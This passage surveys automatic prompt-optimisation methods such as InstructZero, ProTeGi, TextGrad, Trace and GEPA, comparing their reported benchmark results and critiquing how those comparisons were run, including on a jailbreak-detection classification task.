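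The small validation set is one likely source of instability. With 20 items, scores move in steps of 0.05, and many of the 165 candidates will tie or differ by one lucky answer. The accuracies of 0.65, 0.80 and 1.00 in the stronger-animal example are validation scores, so selection bias has probably inflated them.

The 2023 experiments used only one open-weight model, which Chen and colleagues listed as a limitation. In the 2024 version they added a second, WizardLM-13B, on two tasks, and the choice turned out to matter a great deal:

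| Instruction for ChatGPT written by | Second Letter | Cause Selection |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| InstructZero with Vicuna-13B | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| InstructZero with WizardLM-13B | 0.99 | 0.58 |

On Second Letter, where the model has to give the second letter of a word, Vicuna's best instruction was to give the first vowel. This is wrong, but it works for words like "multilingual", whose second letter is the first vowel. The human instruction, to give the second letter, did much better. On Cause Selection, where the model has to pick which of two sentences describes the cause, the winning instruction was to give "a positive or negative output depending on the input". It beat a sensible human instruction by 34 points, even though it doesn't mention causes.

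These examples show that a successful search reveals only a limited amount about the closed model. ChatGPT never receives the vector, whose ten numbers affect only what Vicuna writes. The same numbers would produce different text with a different random matrix or open-weight model. The instruction is readable, but it doesn't explain how ChatGPT solves the task either, because a wrong or empty description of the task can still earn a high score.

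The tasks were also simple, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that none required planning over several steps. They did try school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, searching for an opening phrase to replace "Let's think step by step". ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.3%. Chu, Lee and Kim (2025), in *PRESTO*, repeated this test with GPT-4.1, which scored 91.2% with the standard phrase and 90.8% with InstructZero's. The difference is five questions out of 1,319, so the search brought no improvement on the newer model.

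### Many vectors, one instruction

Vicuna can write the same instruction in response to many different soft prompts. Each repeat wastes 20 rollouts on an instruction that the program has already scored. The instruction-coupled kernel doesn't solve this because, as Lin and colleagues point out, it can use ChatGPT's answers only for vectors already tried. For a new vector, it can use only distances between vectors, which don't show whether Vicuna will repeat an instruction.

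INSTINCT, the method Lin and colleagues proposed, judges similarity inside the open-weight model. Vicuna reads the soft prompt and the examples, and the program takes the activations of the last token in the final layer, a list of 5,120 numbers. Soft prompts that lead to the same instruction tend to have similar activations, even when the soft prompts themselves are far apart. A small neural network replaces the Gaussian process and learns to predict scores from these activations. The program then picks the vector with the highest value of

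predicted score + ν × uncertainty,

where ν sets how much to favour exploration. To save computation, it chooses from 10,000 vectors whose activations it has worked out in advance.

With the same budget of 165 vectors, INSTINCT had an average rank of 1.87 on the 30 tasks and was best or joint best on 17. But on Second Letter it averaged 0.10, against 0.43 for InstructZero and 0.75 for APE. Lin and colleagues found that adding a single solved example to every candidate during the search improved INSTINCT on most of the harder tasks. On a debugging task, accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.63, so one example can evidently supply information that a long search for the right wording missed.

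Hu, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization*, removed the duplicates before the search began. Their method, ZOPO, first has a language model write a pool of instructions and keeps one vector for each distinct instruction. It then uses the scores of nearby candidates to estimate which direction would raise the score, steps that way, and moves to the closest candidate in the pool. The search stays local because, in a sample of 300 random instructions per task, near-perfect ones were rare but fairly good ones were common. ZOPO was best or joint best on 14 of 20 harder tasks in a comparison that included InstructZero and INSTINCT.

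Chu and colleagues measured the duplication and then exploited it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 different soft prompts, and it wrote only about 6,500 different instructions. More than 1,000 of the soft prompts produced the same instruction. Their method, PRESTO, first groups the soft prompts that produce the same instruction. When it scores an instruction, it assigns that score to every soft prompt in the group, so the 165 evaluations yield more than 2,300 scored vectors to learn from. Sharing scores raised mean accuracy on 20 tasks from 51.9% to 59.6%, and two further changes raised it to 62.9%.

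The average ranks from the two sets of experiments, where 1 is best, put InstructZero close to APE both times:

| Method | ChatGPT, 30 tasks, 4 methods (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, 20 tasks, 7 methods (Chu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| APE | 2.60 | 4.25 |
| InstructZero | 2.57 | 4.80 |
| INSTINCT | 1.87 | 3.70 |
| ZOPO | not tested | 3.05 |
| PRESTO | not tested | 1.90 |

The INSTINCT, ZOPO and PRESTO papers each report that their own method performed best, so their results call for some caution. But Chu and colleagues had no stake in how the older methods ranked, and they also found that INSTINCT and ZOPO improved on InstructZero.

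Hu and colleagues also questioned whether a soft prompt is needed. Because ChatGPT generally wrote better instructions than Vicuna did from random soft prompts, they tried a version of ZOPO in which ChatGPT writes the pool of instructions and a separate program turns each one into a vector. This reverses InstructZero's order, since the text comes first and the vector only places it near similar texts. The ChatGPT version scored 96.7% on the Second Letter task, compared with 25.7% for the Vicuna version, but it scored 61% on a rhyming task where the Vicuna version scored 100%.

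Recent work has continued in this direction. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) applies Bayesian optimisation to system prompts. *GRAPE* (2026) tests a new search method on a pool of 5,014 ready-written mathematics prompts, each with a known accuracy for the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. The method proposes a point in embedding space and then selects the nearest prompt in the pool. No model has to turn a vector into words, but the search can't find a prompt better than the best one in the pool.

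## Editing a prompt from written criticism of its errors

ProTeGi (Pryzant et al., 2023) shows the optimiser model the target model's errors, which InstructZero does not do. Both models can be closed, because only text passes between them.

### One round of the search

In the main experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo served as both target and optimiser. The search starts from one handwritten prompt and runs for six rounds. In each round, the program takes every prompt it is currently keeping, called a parent, and does the following:

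1. It runs the parent on a minibatch of 64 labelled items and collects the ones the target model got wrong.
2. It shows the optimiser model the parent and four of these errors, and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. It does the same with other groups of four errors.
3. For each reason, the optimiser model receives the parent, the errors and the reason, and writes one improved prompt.
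4. The optimiser model paraphrases each improved prompt twice, keeping the meaning.
5. The program picks eight of the resulting prompts at random as the parent's successors.

Each group of four errors produces four rewrites and eight paraphrases, so the program discards some prompts without scoring them. It then scores the successors of all the parents together and keeps the best four as parents for the next round. Keeping several prompts at each stage is called beam search, and the four prompts it keeps are the beam. In the published pseudocode, the program doesn't compare parents with their successors, so the beam can get worse if every rewrite is bad.

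One of the test tasks used Liar, a dataset of 4,000 statements, each labelled as a lie or not. The first prompt was an instruction to decide whether a statement was a lie (Yes) or not (No), based on the context and other information. In one item, a Republican senator from Texas had claimed in a speech at Liberty University that small businesses were closing in record numbers. The label was Yes, but the target model answered No.

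The optimiser model wrote that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible biases or agenda. Its revised prompt instructed the target model to decide "if the statement is true (Yes) or false (No)" from the context, the sources referenced and the speaker's potential biases.

The criticism is reasonable, but the rewrite also reversed the labels, so "Yes" now means the truth instead of a lie. If the target model judged 64% of statements correctly and followed the new wording exactly, it would score 36%. The two worked examples in the prompt still used the old labels, which might have limited the damage. The rewrite also mentions sources, although this item doesn't list any. ProTeGi doesn't check whether a rewrite still describes the same task, so only a low score can eliminate a rewrite that changes the task.

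### Deciding which candidates to test

Scores from small samples are noisy. On 50 items, the score of a prompt that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the program has to decide which candidates to test further. Pryzant and colleagues treated this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each candidate is an "arm" with an unknown average score, and running it on one random item is a "pull".

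Choosing a prompt is a form of the bandit problem called best-arm identification, where the aim is to find the best arm, even if the search loses money. A gambler who keeps the winnings has a different aim, which is to minimise regret, the amount lost by not always playing the best arm. Nobody uses the answers produced during a prompt search, so only the quality of the prompt chosen at the end matters.

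The rule ProTeGi uses by default, upper confidence bound (UCB), was nevertheless designed for the gambler. At step t it tests the candidate with the highest value of

Q(p) + c √(ln t / N(p)),

where Q(p) is the candidate's average score so far, N(p) is the number of items it has been tested on, and c sets how much to favour candidates with few tests. Suppose t is 100 and c is 2, the value in the experiments. A candidate averaging 0.80 on 25 items gets 0.80 + 0.86 = 1.66, and one averaging 0.70 on 16 items gets 0.70 + 1.07 = 1.77, so the program tests the second.

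Pryzant and colleagues compared UCB with an even split of the tests and with three other rules. UCB-E is a version of UCB that explores more. Successive rejects tests the remaining candidates equally and drops the worst one after each phase, while successive halving drops the bottom half. With an average of 50 evaluations per candidate, the F1 scores were:

| Selection rule | Jailbreak detection | Liar |
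|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| UCB-E | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Successive rejects | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Successive halving | 0.80 | 0.62 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's Yes answers that are right and the share of true Yes items that the model finds, so it is low if either share is low.

Pryzant and colleagues had expected successive rejects to perform best, since it is provably optimal for finding the best arm. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, argued that UCB was the wrong choice and tested it with much smaller budgets. They tried several selection rules in ProTeGi with GPT-3.5, allowing five evaluations per candidate. Averaged over 12 tasks, accuracy was 0.64 with UCB, 0.69 with a rule that can drop a weak candidate after any test, and 0.73 with a rule that also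 predicts scores from the candidates' embeddings, similar to InstructZero's statistical model.

The two sets of results differ mainly in budget. In a separate test with a fixed pool of 30 prompts, Shi and colleagues found that all the rules, including an even split, did about equally well once each candidate had about 30 evaluations. UCB's 8-point lead over an even split at 50 evaluations is therefore surprising, especially because UCB with c = 2 spreads its tests fairly evenly. If each step tests one item, then after 400 steps a candidate that has averaged ten points less than another will have had about 38 tests, compared with 50 for the other. Some of UCB's lead may be noise, since the scores come from only three trials.

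### What a search costs

The first round has one parent and eight successors. Each successor is evaluated 50 times, so the round needs 400 scoring calls to the target model. Each later round has four parents and 32 successors and needs 1,600 scoring calls, which brings the total for six rounds to 8,400. Running the parents on their minibatches adds 64 calls in the first round and 256 in each later round, or 1,344 in all. Writing the criticisms, rewrites and paraphrases requires additional calls.

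Pryzant and colleagues also ran the search with as few as 12 evaluations per candidate, and results generally got worse as the number of evaluations fell. Rate limits on calls could make a run take more than an hour even with few evaluations.

Much of this effort may be unnecessary. Scores on all four tasks peaked at around three rounds, after which the search either overfitted its training items or got stuck. The last three rounds account for 4,800 of the 8,400 scoring calls.

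### How much the criticism added

Besides Liar, the tasks were detecting hate speech in English comments, sarcasm in Arabic tweets, and jailbreak attacks, which are messages meant to make an AI system break its own rules. The main results are averages over three trials with the January 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo.

ProTeGi's F1 was on average 15.3% higher than that of the first prompt. It was 3.9% higher than that of a search method from APE, which paraphrased prompts without using their errors and scored as many candidates. It was 8.2% higher than that of a method that added, swapped, paraphrased or deleted phrases, which often produced broken English such as "Sarcastic this tweet?"

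By these averages, the undirected search achieved roughly three quarters of ProTeGi's improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many wordings and keeping the best, and the criticism added less. This fits with the finding in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that criticism based on deliberately wrong answers did not significantly lower accuracy.

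The comparison with the first prompt also favours ProTeGi, because its reported score is the highest test score in the final beam of four. With 150 test items per task, the measured accuracy of a prompt whose true accuracy is 64% has a standard error of about 4 points. If the four prompts were equally good and made unrelated errors, the highest of their scores would be about 4 points too high on average. Rewrites of the same prompt make many of the same errors, so the real effect is probably smaller. The first prompt had only one score, so its result was not inflated in this way. The undirected search's result presumably was, since the paper describes this scoring method as applying throughout.

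A larger experiment ran both methods 12 times with only six evaluations per candidate. On jailbreak detection, ProTeGi's accuracy was 0.81 and the undirected search's was 0.76. ProTeGi also led by 0.64 to 0.62 on Liar and by one point on each of the other two tasks. The standard errors were at most 0.009, but they seem to cover only the variation between searches. If each trial had drawn a fresh set of 150 Liar items, that alone would have produced a standard error of about 0.011, but the reported figure for ProTeGi is 0.005. The trials therefore probably shared the same 150 items, on which a two-point lead amounts to three answers.

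Beam search helped in Pryzant and colleagues' original experiments. They compared it with a greedy search, which follows one prompt at a time, and with a single large round of candidates, using the same number of calls for each method.

| Search | Jailbreak detection | Liar | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Greedy | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Beam of four | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

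Beam search's advantage over greedy search did not carry over to a newer model. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested both on the open-weight model Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of the optimiser the same. The average score over four tasks rose from 48.8 to 54.9 with greedy selection and to 54.0 with a beam of four. The beam did better on one task and worse on three.

The choice of model affected performance more than the search method did. On jailbreak detection, ProTeGi reached 0.55 with the original GPT-3, 0.85 with GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.88 with GPT-4. Because each model was both target and optimiser, it is unclear whether the gains came from better criticism or better classification.

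### Edits that change the task

Besides the errors with reversed labels, one edit went wrong by changing the task. In the jailbreak task, one message was a request for a list of common child-grooming techniques for a school project. It was labelled Yes, meaning a jailbreak attack, but the target model had answered No. The optimiser model criticised the prompt as "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks", although detecting them was the task. Its rewrite told the target model to classify whether a message was related to child grooming.

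That prompt would get this message right but miss nearly every other kind of attack. Testing it on a varied set of scoring items should eliminate it, but a small set might contain too few other attacks. The target model's original answer was also defensible, because its prompt defined a jailbreak as an attempt to break through an AI system's protections, and a direct question hardly fits that definition. The annotators had evidently used a broader definition, which the optimiser model had to infer from the errors.

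The sarcasm prompt changed less. The only criticism was that it was not specific enough, and the question in the rewrite was whether a tweet satirically ridiculed a person or organisation, which leaves out sarcasm about anything else. Pryzant and colleagues noticed that the rewrite of the hate-speech prompt made little use of the criticism and relied instead on the optimiser model's own definition of hate speech.

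Pryzant and colleagues say that in the successful cases, vague descriptions became "more precise annotation instructions". A higher score on such a task may mean only that the new prompt explains the labels better, since the target model could already have had the skill to apply them.

### Passing criticism back through several steps

ProTeGi edits a single prompt whose answers it can score directly, but many applications have several steps. For example, one prompt might tell a model to write a search query, and a second might tell the model to answer a question from the documents the search engine returns. If the final answer is wrong, the first prompt may be at fault, but the developer usually has no labels for good and bad queries.

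Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, proposed sending criticism backwards through the steps, much as backpropagation sends derivatives through the layers of a model. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*. The program records which texts went into producing which others. In the simplest case, a prompt produces an answer and the answer receives an evaluation. The optimiser model then gets three requests:

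1. Given the answer and its evaluation, explain how to improve the answer.
2. Given the prompt, the answer and the criticism of the answer, explain how to improve the prompt.
3. Given the prompt and the criticism of the prompt, write a new prompt.

For a longer chain, the program repeats the second request at each step, working backwards. In the search example, the criticism of the answer might be that it gives the population of the wrong town. The criticism of the documents would then be that none covers the right town, and the criticism of the query would be that it left out the county. The first prompt could then be edited to include an instruction to give place names in full.

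The general rule for a text v is

criticism(v) = the collection of ∇(v, w, criticism(w)) for every text w that v helped to produce,

where ∇ is a request to the optimiser model. In calculus, the chain rule multiplies derivatives along each path and adds up the paths. Here, a language model rewrites the criticism at every step, and the program puts the comments from different paths together. A system with n links needs up to n of these requests per update.

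In the best-known prompt experiment, GPT-4o optimised a prompt that GPT-3.5-turbo used to count the objects described in a question. After 12 updates, each based on three training items, test accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The program accepted a new prompt only if it did better on the validation set. The final prompt told GPT-3.5-turbo to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the count. This experiment had only one prompt and one answer, so it is weak evidence about longer chains. The stronger model may also have taught the weaker one a way to count.

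Long chains seem to be a problem. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways the criticism fails. If every step adds its comments in full, the text can grow exponentially with the number of steps and may exceed the model's context limit. If the program shortens the comments to prevent this, the early steps receive only generic advice. *TextResNet* (2026) tested chains of up to 20 steps and found that TextGrad's F1 fell rapidly as the chain grew, and that a version that summarised the criticism did worst on long chains. Both papers propose a replacement for TextGrad, which is a reason to look for its weak points, but the difficulty follows naturally from passing advice through many rewrites.

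### Sending back a record of the computation

Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024), in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, avoided the repeated rewriting with a system called Trace. It records each step's inputs and outputs and finds the part of the record that connects the adjustable texts to the final output. It gives that part to the optimiser model with the feedback on the output, and the model works out in a single request which texts to change.

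In one small example, the adjustable number x is −1, and an operation described only as "negative scaling" turns it into a = 2. The program then computes y = a + 1 = 3 and z = a × y = 6, and the feedback is that the output should be larger. The optimiser model can infer from the record of these steps that a more negative x would raise a, and therefore y and z. The final output and the feedback alone would not show which way to move x. Performance fell when Cheng and colleagues hid the record in tests on numerical problems and robot control.

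They also ran TextGrad's own evaluation code with both optimisers. On the object-counting task, Trace reached 89.4% in 56 minutes and TextGrad reached 89.2% in 143 minutes. Trace was faster because it makes one request per update, while TextGrad's requests increase with the number of steps. Neither matched the 91.9% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published, and on a word-sorting task TextGrad scored 72.0% instead of the published 79.8%. The target model was a different version of GPT-3.5-turbo, which may explain the difference.

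Trace can edit program code as well as prompts, so some of its results are hard to interpret as prompt optimisation. On 23 reasoning tasks it averaged 78.6%, against 71.6% for an optimiser that changed only the prompt. But Trace could also rewrite the code that assembled the prompt and extracted the answer, and answers had to be in the right format to count as correct. Its lead was 10.6 points on algorithmic tasks and 1.9 on language tasks.

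Agrawal and colleagues later tested TextGrad and Trace on GPT-4.1 Mini, a 2025 model, as baselines for their own optimiser. Across six tasks, TextGrad raised the average score by 6.1 points and Trace raised it by 3.3. Both methods raised scores by more than 20 points on questions that require combining facts from several documents, but lowered them on competition mathematics.

### Adding praise and a memory of earlier rounds

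ProTeGi uses only errors, and its criticisms don't carry over from one round to the next. *Momentum-Aided Natural Language Gradient Descent for Prompt Optimization* (Cui, Nandyalam and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, MAPO, that changes both. MAPO shows the optimiser model some items that the target got right, asks it to describe the prompt's strengths, and then asks for a new prompt that builds on them. In each round, it also saves one randomly chosen comment from those that led to the best prompts, and includes the saved comments in later requests. Cui and colleagues call this momentum, after a technique in numerical training that carries part of the previous step into the next one.

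On Liar, with the October 2024 release of GPT-3.5-turbo and 200 test items, MAPO reached an F1 of 0.64 and ProTeGi reached 0.58. Pryzant and colleagues had reported a ProTeGi score on this dataset higher than either of these, but Cui and colleagues could not reproduce it, even with the published code.

The praise seems to have mattered more than the memory. On Liar, the version with only praise scored 0.66, the version with only criticism scored 0.60, and the version with both scored 0.65. Removing the memory left the best score at 0.64, but the search took 390 seconds instead of 285 to match ProTeGi's best result. The praise-only version is the standard MAPO, which scored both 0.64 and 0.66 on this dataset, so differences of two points are within the noise. With GPT-4o mini, MAPO had no advantage in F1. It scored 0.625 on Liar against ProTeGi's 0.64, and the two methods tied on hate speech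 and on a task about word meanings.

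## Learning from earlier attempts, from scored lists to GEPA

MAPO passes comments from one round to the next. Other methods pass on earlier prompts and their scores, so that the optimiser model can learn from them in context. The earliest of these methods date from 2022 and 2023 and were originally tested on models that are now several generations old.

### Scored lists and evolution

APE, the baseline in the InstructZero and ProTeGi experiments, comes from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022). A language model writes many instructions from a few solved examples, and APE returns the one that scores best on other examples. The model that writes the instructions never receives a score, so the scores only determine which instruction APE returns.

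OPRO (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the optimiser model a description of the task, some examples, and a list of earlier prompts with the accuracy of each. Suppose the list contains "Solve the problem" at 61%, "Solve the problem step by step" at 68% and "Write out each step, then the answer" at 71%. The optimiser model might infer that explicit requests for working do better, and propose a prompt that asks for numbered steps. OPRO scores the new prompt, adds it to the list and runs the optimiser model again. When the search ends, it returns the highest-scoring prompt. The optimiser model sees only the scores of earlier prompts, without transcripts that could show why some did better.

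EvoPrompt (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a population of prompts and revises them using steps from evolutionary algorithms. In one version, the program picks two prompts, favouring high scorers, and a language model combines them into a new prompt and then varies its wording. In another, the model finds where two prompts differ, changes those parts and works them into a third prompt. Both versions discard low-scoring prompts and return the best one.

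Promptbreeder (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the instructions for changing prompts. Each member of its population pairs a task prompt with a "mutation prompt", for example a request to reword the task prompt for a beginner. The program compares two members and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. Sometimes the language model rewrites the mutation prompt as well, so mutation prompts that lead to good task prompts spread through the population.

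In *promptolution*, Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025) ran some of these methods on a newer model, Gemma 3 27B, which was both target and optimiser. Each search could use up to a million tokens, which cost less than $0.15. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and rating the sentiment of a text on a five-point scale (SST-5).

| Method | GSM8K | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three unoptimised prompts | 78.1 | 44.6 |
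| OPRO | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| EvoPrompt | 91.0 | 53.3 |
| CAPO | 93.7 | 56.3 |

The prompt OPRO chose had the best development-set score of its run but did worse than ordinary prompts on the mathematics test set. CAPO, an evolutionary method, came first on both tasks, but some of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed it, so the result deserves some caution. Unlike OPRO and EvoPrompt, CAPO also chooses worked examples to put in the prompt.

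### Choosing instructions and examples together

Worked examples are harder to choose when an application calls the model several times, because developers rarely have any for the intermediate steps. DSPy, a programming framework that Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues released in 2023, handles this by treating the application as one program. The developer specifies each component's inputs and outputs, for example a question and a summary as inputs and a search query as the output, and an optimiser fills in the prompts.

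MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimisers, first runs the program on training items and keeps the runs that end in a right answer. The intermediate steps of these runs become worked examples for the components that produced them, though a run can succeed despite a bad query. A language model also writes several possible instructions for each component.

The second stage picks a combination of instructions and examples. In the setting that Agrawal and colleagues used, MIPROv2 prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. If each component can use any instruction with any set of examples, it has 18 × 18 = 324 possible prompts, and a system with four components has 324⁴, or about 11 billion. There are too many to test them all, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation, as InstructZero does, but searches over these fixed options instead of vectors. It tries some combinations, estimates which options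 appear more often in the good ones than in the bad ones, and tries more combinations with those options.

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared optimising a prompt's instructions with optimising its examples. It found that optimising the examples often worked better, even with a method as simple as drawing random sets and keeping the best. The optimised examples also generalised better to test items. Much of the gain from optimised instructions came from "quasi-exemplars", passages inside an instruction that work like examples. InstructZero's winning text for Letters List, which includes the word "matter" with its letters spaced out, is a clear case.

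Later results are more mixed. When Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 Mini, it averaged 58.7 across six tasks with examples and 57.1 without. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the entire gain of 20 points came from examples. On PUPA, a privacy task, the version without examples did better by 8.5 points. Their own optimiser, GEPA, which writes only instructions, averaged 65.2. They attribute the change since Wan and colleagues' study partly to newer models being better at following instructions and analysing their own outputs.

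GEPA's instructions can still include examples, however. The HotpotQA prompt contains a sample search query about the population of the Madeira archipelago. GEPA's success is therefore good evidence that text written from transcripts can beat a chosen set of examples, but weaker evidence that examples no longer matter. The instructions also have the practical advantage of being shorter, as MIPROv2's prompts were up to 9.2 times as long.

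### How GEPA works

Agrawal and colleagues posted GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, in July 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. Agrawal and colleagues presented it that year as an oral paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each candidate is a complete set of prompts, one for each component of the system, and the search starts from a pool that contains only the developer's simple prompts. The program then repeats these steps:

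1. It picks a candidate from the pool and runs it on three training items, recording each component's input, reasoning and output.
2. It collects a score for each run and, where possible, feedback in words.
3. It takes the next component in rotation and gives the optimiser model that component's prompt, the transcripts, the scores and the feedback. The optimiser model works out what went right or wrong and writes a new prompt.
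4. It runs the changed system on the same three items and discards the change unless the average score rises.
5. It runs a successful candidate on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, the output is the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

Like ProTeGi and TextGrad, GEPA works from written criticism, but its optimiser model is given whole transcripts, including successful ones. For HotpotQA, the feedback lists the relevant documents the system has not yet retrieved, and for a coding task it can include the compiler's error messages. New candidate prompts build on old ones, so lessons from one batch of three items stay in the prompt while later batches add to them.

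The starting prompt for writing HotpotQA's second search query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's final version for GPT-4.1 Mini was a page long. It included an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and an instruction to use the second query to search for a connected one instead of rephrasing the question.

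Every request to the optimiser model includes an instruction to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt. This is useful when the facts recur, but it can also lead the model to add notes on particular training items. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimised the prompt of an agent for command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after another, mostly through lessons labelled with the names of individual tasks, and it transferred badly to other tasks. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a mathematics prompt, which included advice on one specific kind of geometry problem.

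Step 4 is a weak filter because three items are too few to measure a prompt's accuracy well. Suppose the old and new prompts are both right 60% of the time, with independent answers. The new one will still score higher on three items about 34% of the time by luck. A good edit can also fail, because no prompt can outscore a parent that got all three items right, which happens 22% of the time at this accuracy. The full validation run corrects for edits that passed by luck, but it uses many rollouts. HotpotQA had 300 validation items and a budget of 6,871 rollouts, enough to validate at most 22 candidates.

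A small budget can therefore run out before GEPA finds a better prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs with a budget of 250. On the main test model, the rate was 71% at that budget and 5% at 1,000. The paper proposes a rival method for small budgets, which could bias its comparisons, but it is easy to verify that a prompt is unchanged. The million-token budget in Zehle and colleagues' test was also small for GEPA, which scored 84.7 on GSM8K and 42.0 on SST-5, behind EvoPrompt on both.

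### Keeping prompts that are best on at least one item

In step 1, GEPA doesn't simply pick the candidate with the best average. It looks for candidates that do better than all the others, or tie for best, on at least one validation item. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores on four items:

| Prompt | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.65 |
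| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.475 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.625 |

A greedy search would keep editing A. A beam of two would keep A and C and lose B, the only prompt that handles item 4. GEPA keeps A and B because C is not the best on any item. It then picks one of them at random, weighted by the number of items on which each is best, so A has a 3/4 chance and B a 1/4 chance. If B contains a trick that solves item 4, the search can still build on it.

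The name comes from the Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt dominates. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. C would belong to the frontier under that definition, because it beats A on item 4 and B on the rest. GEPA's rule is therefore stricter. Domination matters when prompts tie for the best score on an item. If C scored 0.9 on item 1, it would tie with A and stay in the draw. If it also scored only 0.2 on item 4, A would dominate it and GEPA would drop it.

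When items are marked simply right or wrong, ties are common and the published rule becomes quite permissive. If two prompts get 180 and 150 of 300 items right, and there are 60 items that neither solves, they tie at zero on those 60. The first prompt then has the best score, alone or tied, on 240 items and the second on 210, so GEPA picks them with probabilities of 53% and 47%. It thus spreads its effort widely, whereas a greedy search would work only on the better prompt.

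This breadth seems to help. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule averaged 61.3, while greedy selection and a beam of four both averaged about 54 or 55. GEPA's rule was the best of the three on all four tasks.

GEPA can also merge two candidates that descend from the same ancestor. If one branch has improved the prompt for search queries and the other has improved the prompt for summaries, the merged system takes both improved prompts. Merging raised the average score for GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered it for Qwen3 8B from 54.8 to 52.4, mostly because its score on one task fell by ten points. Agrawal and colleagues used the same settings for both models and suspect that these were wrong for Qwen3.

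### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The claim that drew most attention is in the paper's subtitle, that reflective prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that answers with high scores become more likely. The version in the comparison, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same item and gives answer i the weight

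Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its score and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If 3 of 12 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 12 get the same score, the weights are zero and the group teaches the model nothing. GRPO thus learns from one number per rollout, while GEPA also uses the text.

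Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from 2025. HotpotQA requires the system to search for several documents to answer a question, and HoVer requires it to do the same to check a claim. IFBench tests whether answers obey precise constraints, and PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without leaking private details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are sets of mathematics problems.

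| Task | Unoptimised | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.8 | 3,936 |

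Agrawal and colleagues report in their conference abstract that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, compared with the 24,000 that GRPO used on every task. But a user can't tell at that point that further search won't find a better prompt. Over its full search budget, GEPA used about 6 times fewer rollouts than GRPO on average, and 3 to 13 times fewer on individual tasks.

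Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, GEPA is ahead by an average of only 0.7 points, and on AIME-2025 it loses by 6. GEPA's written feedback is also most valuable on the two search tasks, because it lists the documents the system missed. GRPO received only a score, so the experiment changes both the part of the system that learns and the information it learns from.

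The training run was also small. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their own run had 500 steps of 48 rollouts each and trained LoRA matrices instead of all the weights. They report accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update, and if those are the same steps, the weights changed only 25 times. GRPO barely improved HotpotQA and slightly worsened IFBench, which suggests that training had made little progress. Using LoRA doesn't seem to explain this, since full fine-tuning left a similar gap between GRPO and GEPA on a simplified version of HoVer.

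The comparison is good evidence that GEPA learns faster than GRPO when rollouts are scarce and feedback is rich. It doesn't show that the best prompt outperforms the best weights, because GRPO training stopped at a fixed budget.

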